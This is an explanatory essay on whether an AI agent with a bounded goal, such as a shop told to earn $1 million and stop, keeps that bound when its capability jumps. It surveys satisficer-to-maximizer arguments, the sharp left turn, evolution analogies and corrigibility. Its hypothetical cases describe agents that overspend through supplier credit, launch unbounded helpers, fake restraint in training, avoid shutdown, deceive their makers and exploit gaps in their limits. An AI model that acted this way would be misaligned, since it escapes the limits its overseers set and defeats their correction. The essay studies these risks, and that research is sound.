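# When an AI agent's capability grows faster than its ability to keep its own goals limited

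## Limited goals, drift and jumps in capability

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as writing code, sending emails or spending money. Some goals have no natural end. For example, an agent told to maximize a company's profit can always look for another dollar. An agent has *limited ambition* if its goals call for only bounded results, effort, resources or influence. Such agents appeal to people who worry about AI safety because the standard AI takeover scenarios start with an agent whose goal is always easier to achieve with more power, and an agent with limited ambition has less reason to seize much power.

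Limited goals are appealing only as long as the limits hold. A sudden gain in capability might give an agent the power to exceed its limits before the agent can notice that they have weakened, let alone restore them.

### A shop with a million-dollar target

Suppose a developer gives an agent $100,000, asks it to earn $1 million with an online shop, and tells it to stop there. The task resembles a "modern Turing test" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI lab DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that Suleyman wanted an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million by devising a product, planning the business, finding manufacturers and listing the item. His aim was to measure how well an AI sets goals, plans and executes, whereas the concern here is whether it stops after reaching the target.

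The *goal bound* is the limit in a limited goal. For the shop agent, it consists of an amount ($1 million), a budget ($100,000), a scope (one shop) and a stopping point. An agent can respect one part and break another. For example, it might stop at exactly $1 million but borrow $5 million to get there.

*Drift* is a change that nobody chose in what an agent pursues or in how it understands its goal bound. After months of trading, the shop agent might treat "spend no more than $100,000" as "have no more than $100,000 outstanding at once", which permits unlimited spending over time. An agent *self-corrects* when it notices such drift in its own goals and acts to undo it. This requires *reflective capacity*, the ability to represent its own goals, predict how they may change, and detect that they have changed. *Situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of how people train,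 test and use it, overlaps with reflective capacity but is distinct from it. The shop agent could know that it is in a trial run and still be unable to tell that it now reads its budget differently.

The people responsible for an agent can also repair its goals if they drift. *Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept and assist such correction. A corrigible shop agent whose budget rule has drifted would let the developer fix the rule, and would ideally point out the problem.

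How much these measures help depends on how fast capability grows. A *capability jump* is a large gain in an agent's abilities that happens too quickly for the usual checks and repairs, so the same gain may be a jump for a developer who audits quarterly but not for one who audits daily. An agent with limited ambition may also have a *basin of restraint*, a range of states from which it returns to its goal bound after a small disturbance. If the basin is wide, small amounts of drift would mostly correct themselves.

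### Two strawberries and nothing else

The standard example of "do this and then nothing else" appears in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who credits it to his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI must place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells but not the molecules, and then do nothing else. Only a very capable AI could copy a strawberry cell by cell. If it does so rather than some other impressive thing, its developers have managed to direct it at the task they chose. If it then does nothing, it is either corrigible or unusually well attuned to what people mean by inaction.

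The shop task is similar to the strawberry problem, but earning a million dollars takes only ordinary business skill, so a shop agent could succeed while still being too weak to do much damage. The strawberry problem requires technology that can duplicate living tissue to order. An AI with that technology could use it for many other things, so its restraint would have to come from its goals.

"Nothing else" is also harder to specify than "two". The AI must draw electricity, use chemicals and give off heat, and some of these side effects are part of the task. Soares treats making an AI low-impact and willing to shut down as a separate problem from giving it the right objective. He expects solutions to both problems to fail at what he calls the *sharp left turn*, when an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

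### Three ways a goal bound can fail

A bound on an agent's goal may fail because the agent was too weak to exceed it in training, so the bound was never tested. Suppose the shop agent never earned more than $40,000 in training. The goals "earn up to $1 million" and "earn as much as possible" would then have led to the same actions, and training could have instilled either one. If it instilled the second, the agent will exceed $1 million once it is able to. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

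Today's agents are roughly in this position when they run real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran five businesses each, starting with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. The winner, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lost an average of $89 per business and sold nothing. The test was short, and the goal was open-ended profit. But even if Andon Labs had added a ceiling of $1 million, the results would not have shown whether the models respected it, because no business came near it.

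A simulation can already test what a model does when it reaches a limit on its goal. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average over five runs. A model that earns this much would reach a $5,000 ceiling, and a tester could watch what it did then.

Alternatively, the limit was real and learning changed it, which is drift in the strict sense. The shop agent keeps notes between sessions, or its developer trains it further on sales records, and each adjustment improves its trading a little. No single adjustment removes the budget limit, but hundreds of them together might.

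The remaining possibility is that the agent keeps its goal intact but, to achieve it, replaces itself with something whose goal is unbounded. It might rewrite its own code, build a successor, or start a helper program with the instruction "maximize sales". Delegation like this needs no exotic technology, since the businesses that Faisal describes could all spawn sub-agents. A helper may also keep running after the agent that launched it has reached its target and stopped.

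These three failures need different repairs. An accurate record of the original goal would expose drift. It wouldn't help with an untested bound, because the goal hasn't changed; the agent would have to compare its goal with what its developer intended. With replacement, the agent that might have objected to the change has approved it. Self-correction, in the sense of undoing drift, therefore directly addresses only the first failure. The others need better tests, corrigibility, or a design that rules out unbounded successors.

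### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Whether an agent with a modest goal would approve a replacement with an immodest one has been an open question since at least 2011. The question concerns two idealized designs. A *maximizer* always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that scores outcomes and expected utility is its probability-weighted average. A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) gives an example in which utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9. The satisficer reaches this threshold once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

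Capping an agent's utility does not limit its effort if the agent still maximizes expected utility. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an agent whose task is to paint a car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Further pink cars add no utility, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance, so the agent keeps using resources to make success more certain. A shop agent of this type would earn its million and then guard it endlessly against lawsuits, bank failures and the possibility that it had miscounted. Its goal limits the amount it seeks but not the effort or resources it uses, so it lacks limited ambition in the full sense. A satisficer that accepts any plan with expected utility of at least 0.95 does not have this incentive.

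Armstrong's argument is that the satisficer has a different leak. Whenever a decision comes up, a maximizer of U picks the option with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes picks a lower one. Hence, writing E for expected value,

E[U, if a U-maximizer exists] ≥ E[U, if a U-satisficer exists].

A satisficer with a strategy for reaching its threshold could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the strategy. This is easier if the strategy is complicated and the transformation is simple, as it would be for an agent that can already improve itself. Armstrong allows an exception where other agents would punish it for being a maximizer. Otherwise, he concludes, one should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless very well-designed rules prevent the transformation.

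This establishes less than the title suggests. The inequality shows only that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, along with every other plan above the threshold. The appeal to ease is an added assumption, because the satisficer's rule doesn't rank easy plans above hard ones. Which plan it chooses depends on how it searches and breaks ties, which the definition doesn't specify.

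In some cases, though, a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A commenter on the post, BruceyB, imagined Sally the Satisficer on a game show, again with a threshold of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines those she gets 10. As a satisficer, she cannot decline the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, which raises the expected utility to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

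She has to do this only because she decides one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 without any rewriting. Armstrong took this as further support, because a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer in many situations.

Another commenter objected that the result is an artifact of the setup. The agent's utility function counts paperclips without limit and the threshold sits outside it, so the agent discards the threshold when it can. With the limit inside the utility function, the commenter argued, the agent would have no urge to become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, and the two more or less agreed that they differed only on terminology. A safety problem remains, however, because moving the limit inside brings back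 the problem of the pink car. A threshold on *expected* utility also has an odd consequence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion has an expected value of $1 million, so a shop agent with a $1 million threshold could stake everything on that gamble and count its job as done.

### An agent with a ceiling as well as a floor

Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) gives a counterexample to the idea that every self-modifying agent ends up as a maximizer. Its agents try to keep expected utility within a range, with an upper bound as well as a lower one. A shop agent of this kind might aim for expected earnings between $900,000 and $1.1 million. If a profit maximizer in its place could expect to earn $10 million, becoming one would break the agent's rule. A satisficer's rule would allow the change because it sets only a lower bound.

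His worked example has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and an agent that wants its expected utility to lie between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one action, and the agent must choose between the two that remain. One policy that works is to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. Its expected value is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, right in the middle of the range. Yet the policy goes in a circle, and no maximizer of any utility function has circular preferences. Every policy that ranks the three actions consistently misses the range, because reversing any one of those choices shifts the average by at least 5/3. Only the circle, its mirror image and suitable random mixtures will serve. (The agent could also wait to see which action goes, and would then manage well enough; with values of 0, 4 and 11 it has a reason to change itself beforehand.)

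Some agents therefore do not become maximizers of the utility they started with. But the design is a disappointing way to restrain an agent, as Armstrong acknowledged in the comments. The ceiling applies to an average, so an agent can stay under it by mixing an extreme plan with deliberate failure. The shop agent could pursue the $10 million plan with probability one in ten and otherwise earn nothing, for an expected $1 million. Armstrong thought the design was no real improvement on the satisficer and was highly unstable, likely to modify itself into something else very fast.

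Arbital finds somewhat more promise in Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes relative to what would happen if it did nothing, and avoids narrowing the future further. Unlike a satisficer, it is not indifferent to rewriting itself as a maximizer. But if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of them.

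### Approving one's own kind, and approving nothing else

An agent is *reflectively consistent* in a trait if it would approve of building a successor with the same trait. It is *reflectively stable* in that trait if every successor it would build, and every change it would make to itself, keeps the trait. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with an expected-utility satisficer, which is consistent because it would approve of building another satisficer, but not stable because it may also approve of building a maximizer. A paperclip maximizer is stable in its devotion to paperclips, because a successor that cared about something else would make fewer of them. Stability doesn't make a trait good, so a developer would want it for restraint but be alarmed to find it in a bad goal.

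Sally's case casts doubt even on the weaker property. Before the coin toss, remaining a satisficer is worth 8.5 to her, which is below her threshold, so in that situation she does not approve of being a satisficer. Philosophers have a close counterpart to consistency. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits choosing itself as the decision theory to use. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory are not self-recommending, and he counts this as a reason against them.

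*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that, within one large class of agents, only maximizers are stable. The class consists of agents whose choices depend only on the probabilities of outcomes that each available action offers. In the proof, a leader must appoint a successor before knowing what situation the successor will face. A stable leader's choice must lead to the same outcome probabilities as appointing a faithful successor, one who would act as the leader would. But one can construct two appointment problems that offer identical probabilities in the same order, with the faithful successor listed first in one and second in the other. A leader who considers only the probabilities has to choose the same way in both, so it picks the wrong successor in one of them unless its choices follow the pattern of expected utility maximization. An agent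 that always picks the action with expected value closest to 12 belongs to this class and is not stable. Armstrong's agent with a floor and a ceiling is similar.

The theorem leaves two ways for an agent's goals to stay limited. First, it does not specify which utility function a stable agent maximizes, so the function can be capped, though the agent will then again seek ever more certainty of reaching the cap. Second, the theorem does not cover agents that care how a result comes about. For example, a shop agent that refuses to launch unbounded helpers, whatever the odds, is not choosing by outcome probabilities alone.

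### The objection in five premises

With enough time, a developer, and perhaps the agent, could catch a bound that was never tested, one that had drifted, or an unwise successor. The objection from capability jumps is that there may not be enough time. How likely that is depends mostly on the facts behind premises 1 and 4.

1. *The power to exceed the goal bound can arrive quickly.* An agent that could not earn $1,000 in the spring might be able to earn $100 million by the autumn, with few checks in between.
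2. *The bound can fail at that moment.* New power takes the agent into conditions where nobody has tested the bound. The learning that brought the power may also have shifted the bound, and building a successor may now be among the agent's options.
3. *Repair by the agent itself needs reflective capacity.* It cannot undo a change in its goals that it cannot represent or detect.
4. *That capacity may arrive later than the power.* Skill at trading or engineering does not obviously bring with it the skill of checking one's own goals.
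5. *Once the agent has drifted, it may not want repair.* Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes traits for which an agent with either version prefers to keep the version it has. If restraint is such a trait, a shop agent that now wants ten million will see a return to one million as a loss. Its developer could still step in, provided the agent's corrigibility has not drifted as well.

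## The argument that restraint fails when capability jumps

Soares is the main source of the idea that an agent's power can grow suddenly and its limits can fail at the same moment. His 2022 essay on the sharp left turn is about alignment in general, and restraint is one of several things he expects to fail.

### Skills have an attractor, goals do not

Soares begins by arguing that very different tasks, like playing games, writing software and negotiating contracts, reward the same few habits, such as keeping one's beliefs accurate and checking whether a plan will work. He likens these habits to the laws of arithmetic, which underlie countless separate facts about adding and sharing apples. Because so much of training pushes toward them, good capabilities form what he calls an attractor well, a state that systems tend to reach from many starting points. An AI doesn't need perfect rationality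 to become far more capable. Humans are a long way from it and still outdo chimpanzees at an enormous number of things. The AI doesn't have to redesign itself either, since humans never did.

The well leaves the system's goal open as a "free parameter". Forecasting demand and spotting a dishonest supplier are as useful to a shop agent with a goal of $1 million as to one with a goal of $1 billion. If the agent misjudges its shipping costs, it loses money and has a reason to look for the mistake. If it wrongly comes to believe that its ceiling is $10 million, nothing in the market will correct that belief, and the developer could correct it only by checking.

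Training is more likely to weaken a bound on a goal than to weaken most goals. Whether an agent values kindness makes no difference in the market, but an agent scored on sales gets a lower score each time it turns down a sale that would exceed its bound. Training would then push against the bound, unless the developer scores overshooting as a failure and gives the agent enough chances to overshoot during training.

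One argument for Soares's conclusion is that general intelligence has a short description and human values have a long one, so a training process that favors simple solutions will find intelligence sooner. This argument is weaker when applied to a bound such as "stop at $1 million", which also has a short description. It has more force against limits on scope or side effects, because it is hard to write a short definition of "one shop" that a clever agent could not stretch.

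### What becomes of trained habits

Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which easily trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, and they answer moral questions well. They let certain characters remove them from a game, which the company treats as practice for accepting shutdown, and they refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, which it counts as low impact. Then one system's capabilities jump, in what Soares calls the "sharp left turn." Its training against wishful thinking carries over to the new conditions, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its makers when that is useful.

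The two lessons fare differently because only one conflicts with the system's incentives. For almost any goal, an agent does better if it keeps running and keeps its resources, so an agent that plans well will notice how its habits of restraint hold it back. Soares expects these habits to get "steamrolled", much as a better grasp of arithmetic corrects old mistakes in sums. For example, a shop agent might close the shop at $1 million only because training rewarded closing. Once it can plan years ahead, it may see that a closed shop earns nothing toward whatever else it wants.

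This depends on the agent having some other goal. If its goal really is to earn $1 million and stop, keeping the shop open gains it little, apart from extra certainty that it has reached the goal, which is what kept the pink-car painter busy. The point about incentives therefore applies mainly to limits placed on an unlimited goal, and much less to a goal that is itself limited. In a footnote, Soares recommends giving the first very capable AIs "simple limited goals" that end the period of acute danger, after which they would hand the future over to a process better able to decide what is good. But he doubts that anyone knows how to install a goal that survives the jump in capability.

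*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of his essay, describes how training itself might replace an agent's goal. Early on, a neural network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Developers train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called *weights*, to improve its score. A single coherent planner would score better, so the adjustments lead toward one. But many planners with different goals would score well. A planner also stores its goal in a different form from the old rules, so the adjustments do not copy the old goals across. The change might be gradual, as a part of the network that plans slightly better gains influence over the rest, or it might be abrupt. In a shop agent, "stop at a million" could be one rule among hundreds, and the part that takes over could be the one that finds customers.

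The reviewer admits they don't understand the problem well. The argument also has a gap, because a planner's goals do affect its score when the score depends on respecting limits. If overshooting is possible in training and the developer penalizes it, a planner that wants $1 million should outscore one that wants $1 billion. A planner could fake restraint, but only if it had the situational awareness to know it was in training. The mechanism is most worrying for limits that training never tests.

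Soares says he is summarizing his position rather than arguing for it in full, and he concedes that it is awkward to test. He thinks an AI's good answers to moral questions before its capability jumps are not much evidence against it. Most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived, so people who doubt him may go on doubting until it is too late.

### Three claims and two optional ones

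The argument depends on three main claims. The first has two optional additions that raise the risk.

1. *Capabilities generalize far.* The AI does well in many domains that its training never targeted. This matters because nobody will train an AI to overpower its developers, so it could do so only with skills it learned for other purposes.
   - *Optional: all together.* Skills in different domains take off at the same time.
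   - *Optional: in one step.* The change is abrupt, like water freezing.
2. *Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the change.*
3. *People cannot step in.* Either they don't notice, because the change is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they notice and cannot find a remedy in time.

The argument does not require capability to grow suddenly or all skills to take off together. Steady growth can also outpace a developer who rarely checks the agent, though whether steady progress removes the problem is a separate dispute. If all skills did take off together, that would help restraint in one way, because the agent's ability to monitor its own goals would improve too.

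The claim about alignment techniques has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that existing techniques suit only the older kind of system, and the new kind needs something different in principle. The weak version is that the techniques miss something, as a tool that reads a network's internal states might fail to pick up deceptive reasoning. A goal bound can fail even if only the weak version is true. Suppose the developer enforces the $100,000 budget with an alarm on the shop's bank account. If the agent learns to open credit lines with its suppliers, the alarm will still work as designed, but it will miss what the agent spends on credit.

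### Where a jump could come from

An abrupt change is most plausible if the AI has an *overhang*, a stock of abilities that it cannot yet use well because it lacks one skill. For example, a shop agent might buy shrewdly, write good advertisements and negotiate well, but lose track of any plan that runs longer than a day. Better planning would make all its other abilities more valuable at once. The developer may be surprised by the result, even after watching each ability improve gradually.

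Situational awareness could be the missing skill. An agent that gains it can use it in planning, which makes every other skill more effective. This can happen without any training. Language models already do some tasks much better after seeing a few examples in their input, even though their weights stay the same, because the examples bring out an ability the model already had. Alignment methods that work by adjusting weights can't intervene when capability jumps this way.

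An agent can also learn outside gradient descent. It might write documents for its own later use, search for better instructions to give itself, or start helper programs. Its knowledge then grows while it works, and might reach a critical level long after the developer's last test. Taking away the agent's memory may not prevent this, because an agent that runs a shop, for example, can still read its product listings, order history and the emails it sent.

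Capability could also jump because of a change in how the system thinks. Gradient descent might discover a general method of learning that replaces the many separate tricks the network had used. Or the agent might come across an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, and then be able to do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth.

These mechanisms are conjectures, with no estimate of how likely each one is. For a goal bound, learning through notes deserves the most attention. The developer trains the bound into the weights, but the notes accumulate after training. An entry such as "supplier credit doesn't count toward the budget" changes how the agent behaves without changing the weights.

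### Human evolution as the precedent

The argument has one historical case. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, and biologists measure an organism's success at this by its *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts copies spread through relatives as well as through its own offspring. Selection shaped human ancestors by this standard alone, and it produced creatures that enjoy food and sex. Soares points out that when humans became able to reason about fitness, they did not start eating and having sex to increase their fitness, and they invented condoms. Meanwhile, their abilities grew rapidly, and with their machines they now beat every other animal on airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

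The comparison between evolution and AI rests on a similarity between natural selection and gradient descent. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes both as optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior. Neither process is affected by what the resulting creature wants, as long as it behaves as required.

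Condom use is weaker evidence than it seems that humans don't maximize genetic fitness, because having an unwanted child often doesn't increase a person's fitness, and noble families have planned for centuries to extend their bloodlines. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes a better argument by describing two offers that a fitness maximizer would accept but most people would refuse. The first is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with cold reasoning that serves your genes better. The second is to die on the spot so that something made from your atoms can spread your genes as effectively as those atoms allow. People also love their children, but few would think a child had lost almost all its value if it could live on in silicon without a genome.

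The essay separates this from a stronger claim, that an AI which cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness would produce a future with little good in it. The stronger claim rests on the idea that goals which overlap in ordinary conditions tend to diverge when an agent pursues one to an extreme. Limited ambition should help, because an agent that stops early doesn't reach the extremes, but it helps only while the limit lasts. The stronger claim therefore can't be used to determine whether limits survive.

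Appetite is a closer parallel to a goal bound than contraception is. Humans evolved to want food only until they are full, which worked tolerably well when sugar was scarce. Then humans learned to make ice cream and soft drinks, and many people now feel full too late. The limit barely changed, but human ability created conditions in which it no longer worked. Some people now take drugs such as Ozempic to restrain their appetite again, because overeating harms something they care about, such as their health. A shop agent that overshoots its target may suffer no comparable harm.

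### Did humans jump for reasons of their own?

The main objection to the precedent comes from Quintin Pope, who argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the genes it passes on change very slowly. Human culture got around this bottleneck by passing on what people learned. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learned reached their children, culture would accumulate knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

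AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing budget into one large training run and keep the result instead of training vast numbers of models and deleting each one. Each leading model also uses so much more computing power than the last that even perfect reuse of earlier work would add relatively little. Pope concludes that because the cause of the jump in human capability is absent from AI, people should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress.

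*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap. By the same standard, forecasters would have to reject most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism behind a past event rarely carries over exactly. It is also unclear whether anyone understands the human jump. Animals pass on a good deal outside their genes. Their young imitate them, and about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If animals could pass on learned behavior long before humans appeared, the earlier lack of a way to do so cannot fully explain the jump. Perhaps culture started a second, faster process of evolution, with ideas in place of genes, for reasons nobody has identified.

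Pope's bottleneck has a close counterpart in AI. A chatbot that forgets what it learned from one conversation to the next is much like an animal whose learning dies with it. An agent that keeps good notes avoids this loss. Pope's own explanation of the human jump therefore gives some support to the memory mechanism described above, though the waste that memory would end is surely much smaller than a factor of a billion.

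Pope names two ways AI could progress rapidly: AIs could do AI research, or they could seek out new training data for themselves. The second worries him more, because he thinks a model's values depend far more on its data than on its design. He still expects alignment to keep up. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no technique to conflict disastrously with any advance, except perhaps techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. That is reassuring about the next model, which developers can train with the same techniques, but less so about a shop agent that improves on the job, because nobody is there to reapply them.

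### Breeding for restraint

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the condom example to argue that alignment by gradient descent will fail. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares training to selective breeding instead of natural selection in the wild. A breeder has a trait in mind and chooses which animals reproduce. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would quite plausibly show those traits across the whole range of present human behavior. The traits might eventually fail, but at a level of ability far above the one the breeders worked with.

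Unlike breeders, developers can put a model through thousands of artificial situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behavior, and can partly inspect its internal workings. To select for a bounded goal, a developer could set a target and keep only the agents that stop when they reach it. This would deal with the problem of untested bounds, provided the target is low enough for the agents to reach.

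The developer cannot easily test an agent with temptations as large as those it might later face. An agent that can only run a small shop has few ways to exceed its limits. If it became able to dominate a market or invent new technology, it would have many more, and no safe test could offer some of them. The developer could try to trick the agent into believing that such an option was available, but a capable agent might well see through the trick. Selecting agents for restraint therefore gives good evidence that they will resist temptations like those in training, but weaker evidence about much larger ones.

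### Did human goals survive the jump?

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* draws a hopeful lesson from the same history of human evolution. Natural selection favored fitness, but early humans never wanted fitness itself. Modern humans still want what early humans wanted, and they try to preserve those values. The paper argues that an AI that had a goal and understood its own training would likewise protect its goal. If developers could give the AI a safe goal before its capability jumped, the jump would help preserve that goal, because the AI would stop further training from changing it.

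On this view, whether restraint survives a jump in capability depends on whether the limit is part of the agent's own goal. If the shop agent itself aims to make $1 million and no more, it will defend that aim, but if the limit existed only in the developer's scoring, the agent will disregard it, as humans came to disregard reproductive fitness. This fits the earlier point that instrumental incentives threaten habits more than goals. The hard part, specifying such a goal and instilling it, therefore comes early, and according to the essay, nobody yet knows how to do either.

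A commenter questioned whether human values survived at all. The commenter argued that people 500 years ago, who burned cats alive for entertainment, would have arranged the galaxy in ways that would appall people today. Love and laughter look like the true human values because they lasted, so choosing them afterwards is like drawing the target around the bullet hole. Another commenter thought people from the past would come to agree with people today if they reflected for long enough. The essay's author later wrote that he no longer held the claim "quite as strongly".

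An agent that learns a great deal must also work out what its old goal means in its new circumstances, a difficulty the essay calls goal translation. This may go well for simple pleasures, but limits are especially vulnerable. A shop agent may start with a clear idea of "one shop" and "spending", then learn to run a marketplace with 10,000 sellers or to buy goods with options and guarantees. It must then decide whether the limit applies to each new kind of transaction. Without ever giving up its goal, it could arrive at a reading that permits almost anything, which is drift in the sense used here. The essay raises a similar worry about an agent that is about as fallible as people are, which might misunderstand what it really wants and then lock the misunderstanding in.

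### How much depends on supervision

Part of the disagreement is about how closely people will supervise AI. Humans made progress by repeatedly generating ideas, keeping the ones that worked and building on them. Each round gave them options on which their ancestors' desires had never been tested. An AI that runs this process alone will keep changing the conditions under which it has to apply its goals. People who expect alignment to generalize well usually picture an agent with a robust wish to be helpful, and they see no reason it would lose that wish in a new situation. Pessimists question whether the wish would survive repeated upheavals, most of them caused by the agent's own discoveries.

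If people take part in every round, they can say what they want each time a new option appears. The shop's developer would hear about supplier credit before the agent first used it, and could rule that it counts toward the budget. Human evolution had no such oversight. A designer who made humans 100,000 years ago and returned only today would find many surprises, but AI developers can check on their agents every day. However, close supervision is expensive, and a business that lets its agent decide for itself will move faster than one that approves each step. The evolutionary precedent is therefore a poor guide to an agent under daily review, but it becomes a better one as the developer reviews the agent less often.

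### Judging is easier than doing

Contrary to Soares's conclusion, there is also a case that alignment should generalize *further* than capability, because judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one. Children know what they want years before they can get it. Someone with no idea how to make a superplague can still firmly oppose making one. If an AI picks up human preferences along with everything else it learns about the world, its grasp of what people want should stay ahead of its ability to act.

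Current training methods lend this some support. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is often a small addition to a large network, sometimes a single layer. Adapting a capable model to a task is also cheap. OpenAI spent millions of dollars training GPT-3 but only thousands training it further to summarize text.

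Uncertainty may favor alignment too. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, usually losing little. When it isn't sure how to achieve something, it has no equally simple rule to follow. This is probably the most useful part of the argument for keeping goals limited, because a shop agent could treat every unfamiliar kind of transaction as over the limit until the developer approved it.

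Supporters of this case acknowledge that a reward model has blind spots, and that a much stronger system may find them if it searches for whatever scores highest. Some pessimists would add that human approval is a flawed measure. People misjudge results even in hindsight, and their stated preferences often conflict with what they choose and with what makes them happy. But it is easy to exaggerate how much this matters for simple limits, since people can agree on whether a shop has earned more than $1 million even if they disagree about what makes a life go well.

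### Declining a result within reach

The argument from judgment covers limits only if recognizing a limit is enough to make an agent keep to it. An agent can usually recognize the limit, since one that can earn $10 million can tell that this is more than $1 million. But to keep to a $1 million limit, it must turn down a result it knows it could get, and the ability to judge results doesn't give it a motive to do that. Similarly, a person on a diet can know how many calories are in a cake and still eat it.

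An experiment from March 2026 suggests that an AI's judgment and its actions can differ widely. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The first version trained on 230,000 stories and articles in which an AI faced a choice between good and bad behavior and chose well. The second trained on as many in which the AI chose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through further training in reasoning, largely on mathematics and code, with no safety training.

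On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good behavior scoring highest. In open-ended chat, the versions trained on documents about good and bad behavior mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

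One would expect this if training had taught the model to recognize the better choice without giving it much reason to act on it. But the questions were also the tests most similar to the training documents, and that similarity could also explain the pattern. The result doesn't simply favor Soares either. Further reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of the documents, much as one would expect from his argument, but it improved the model's behavior on all but one of the chat tests. The model was small by the standards of late 2026, and nothing in the experiment resembled a capability jump.

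Limits are also hard to learn from judgments of good and bad outcomes, because exceeding a limit can produce a good outcome. When a shop agent earns more than its target, the result is often good for both the developer and the customers, so a reward model trained to rate outcomes would probably give it a high score. To give it a low score, the model would have to rate what the agent had permission to do. People can judge that too, and developers could collect such ratings, but they would need examples in which a worse outcome gets the higher score because the agent stopped where it should. Even then, a capable agent might look for cases the examples didn't cover. For instance, it could open forty storefronts under one company name, and a reward model trained only on single storefronts might treat them as one shop.

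## How an agent could repair its own limits

An agent that discovers a gap in its limits, such as a rule that lets forty storefronts count as one shop, could exploit the gap or report it to its developer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that one kind of agent would help people find and fix such mistakes, and would get better at this over time. Much of the hope that agents could repair their own limits goes back to his argument, although he was writing about corrigibility rather than limited goals.

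### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent starts with a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass the distortion on, and later generations may add more errors. Christiano's corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It can want this even if it is wrong about those preferences, because an agent with only a rough idea of them still knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better. Agents that start with many different errors would therefore all move toward what the overseer actually wants. Christiano calls this a broad *basin of attraction*.

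Christiano contrasts two pictures of building a series of ever more capable AIs. In one, the builders walk along a balance beam and could fall at any moment. In the other, they walk along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes bring them back after a stumble, as long as they don't jump to a very different part of the landscape. He expects values to drift as people build more powerful systems, and a corrigible system to keep correcting the drift unless it is large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. If he is right, corrigibility protects against many small changes but not against one big one, which a capability jump might cause.

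The agent Christiano has in mind considers what its overseer wants in the short term, including that people be able to correct it. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to. Predicting such preferences doesn't take deep knowledge of human nature. He thinks it is much easier to predict that a person will object to a deception than to devise one, and that agents will get better at such predictions as they get smarter. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is less safe, because a slight difference in values would make it and the overseer adversaries.

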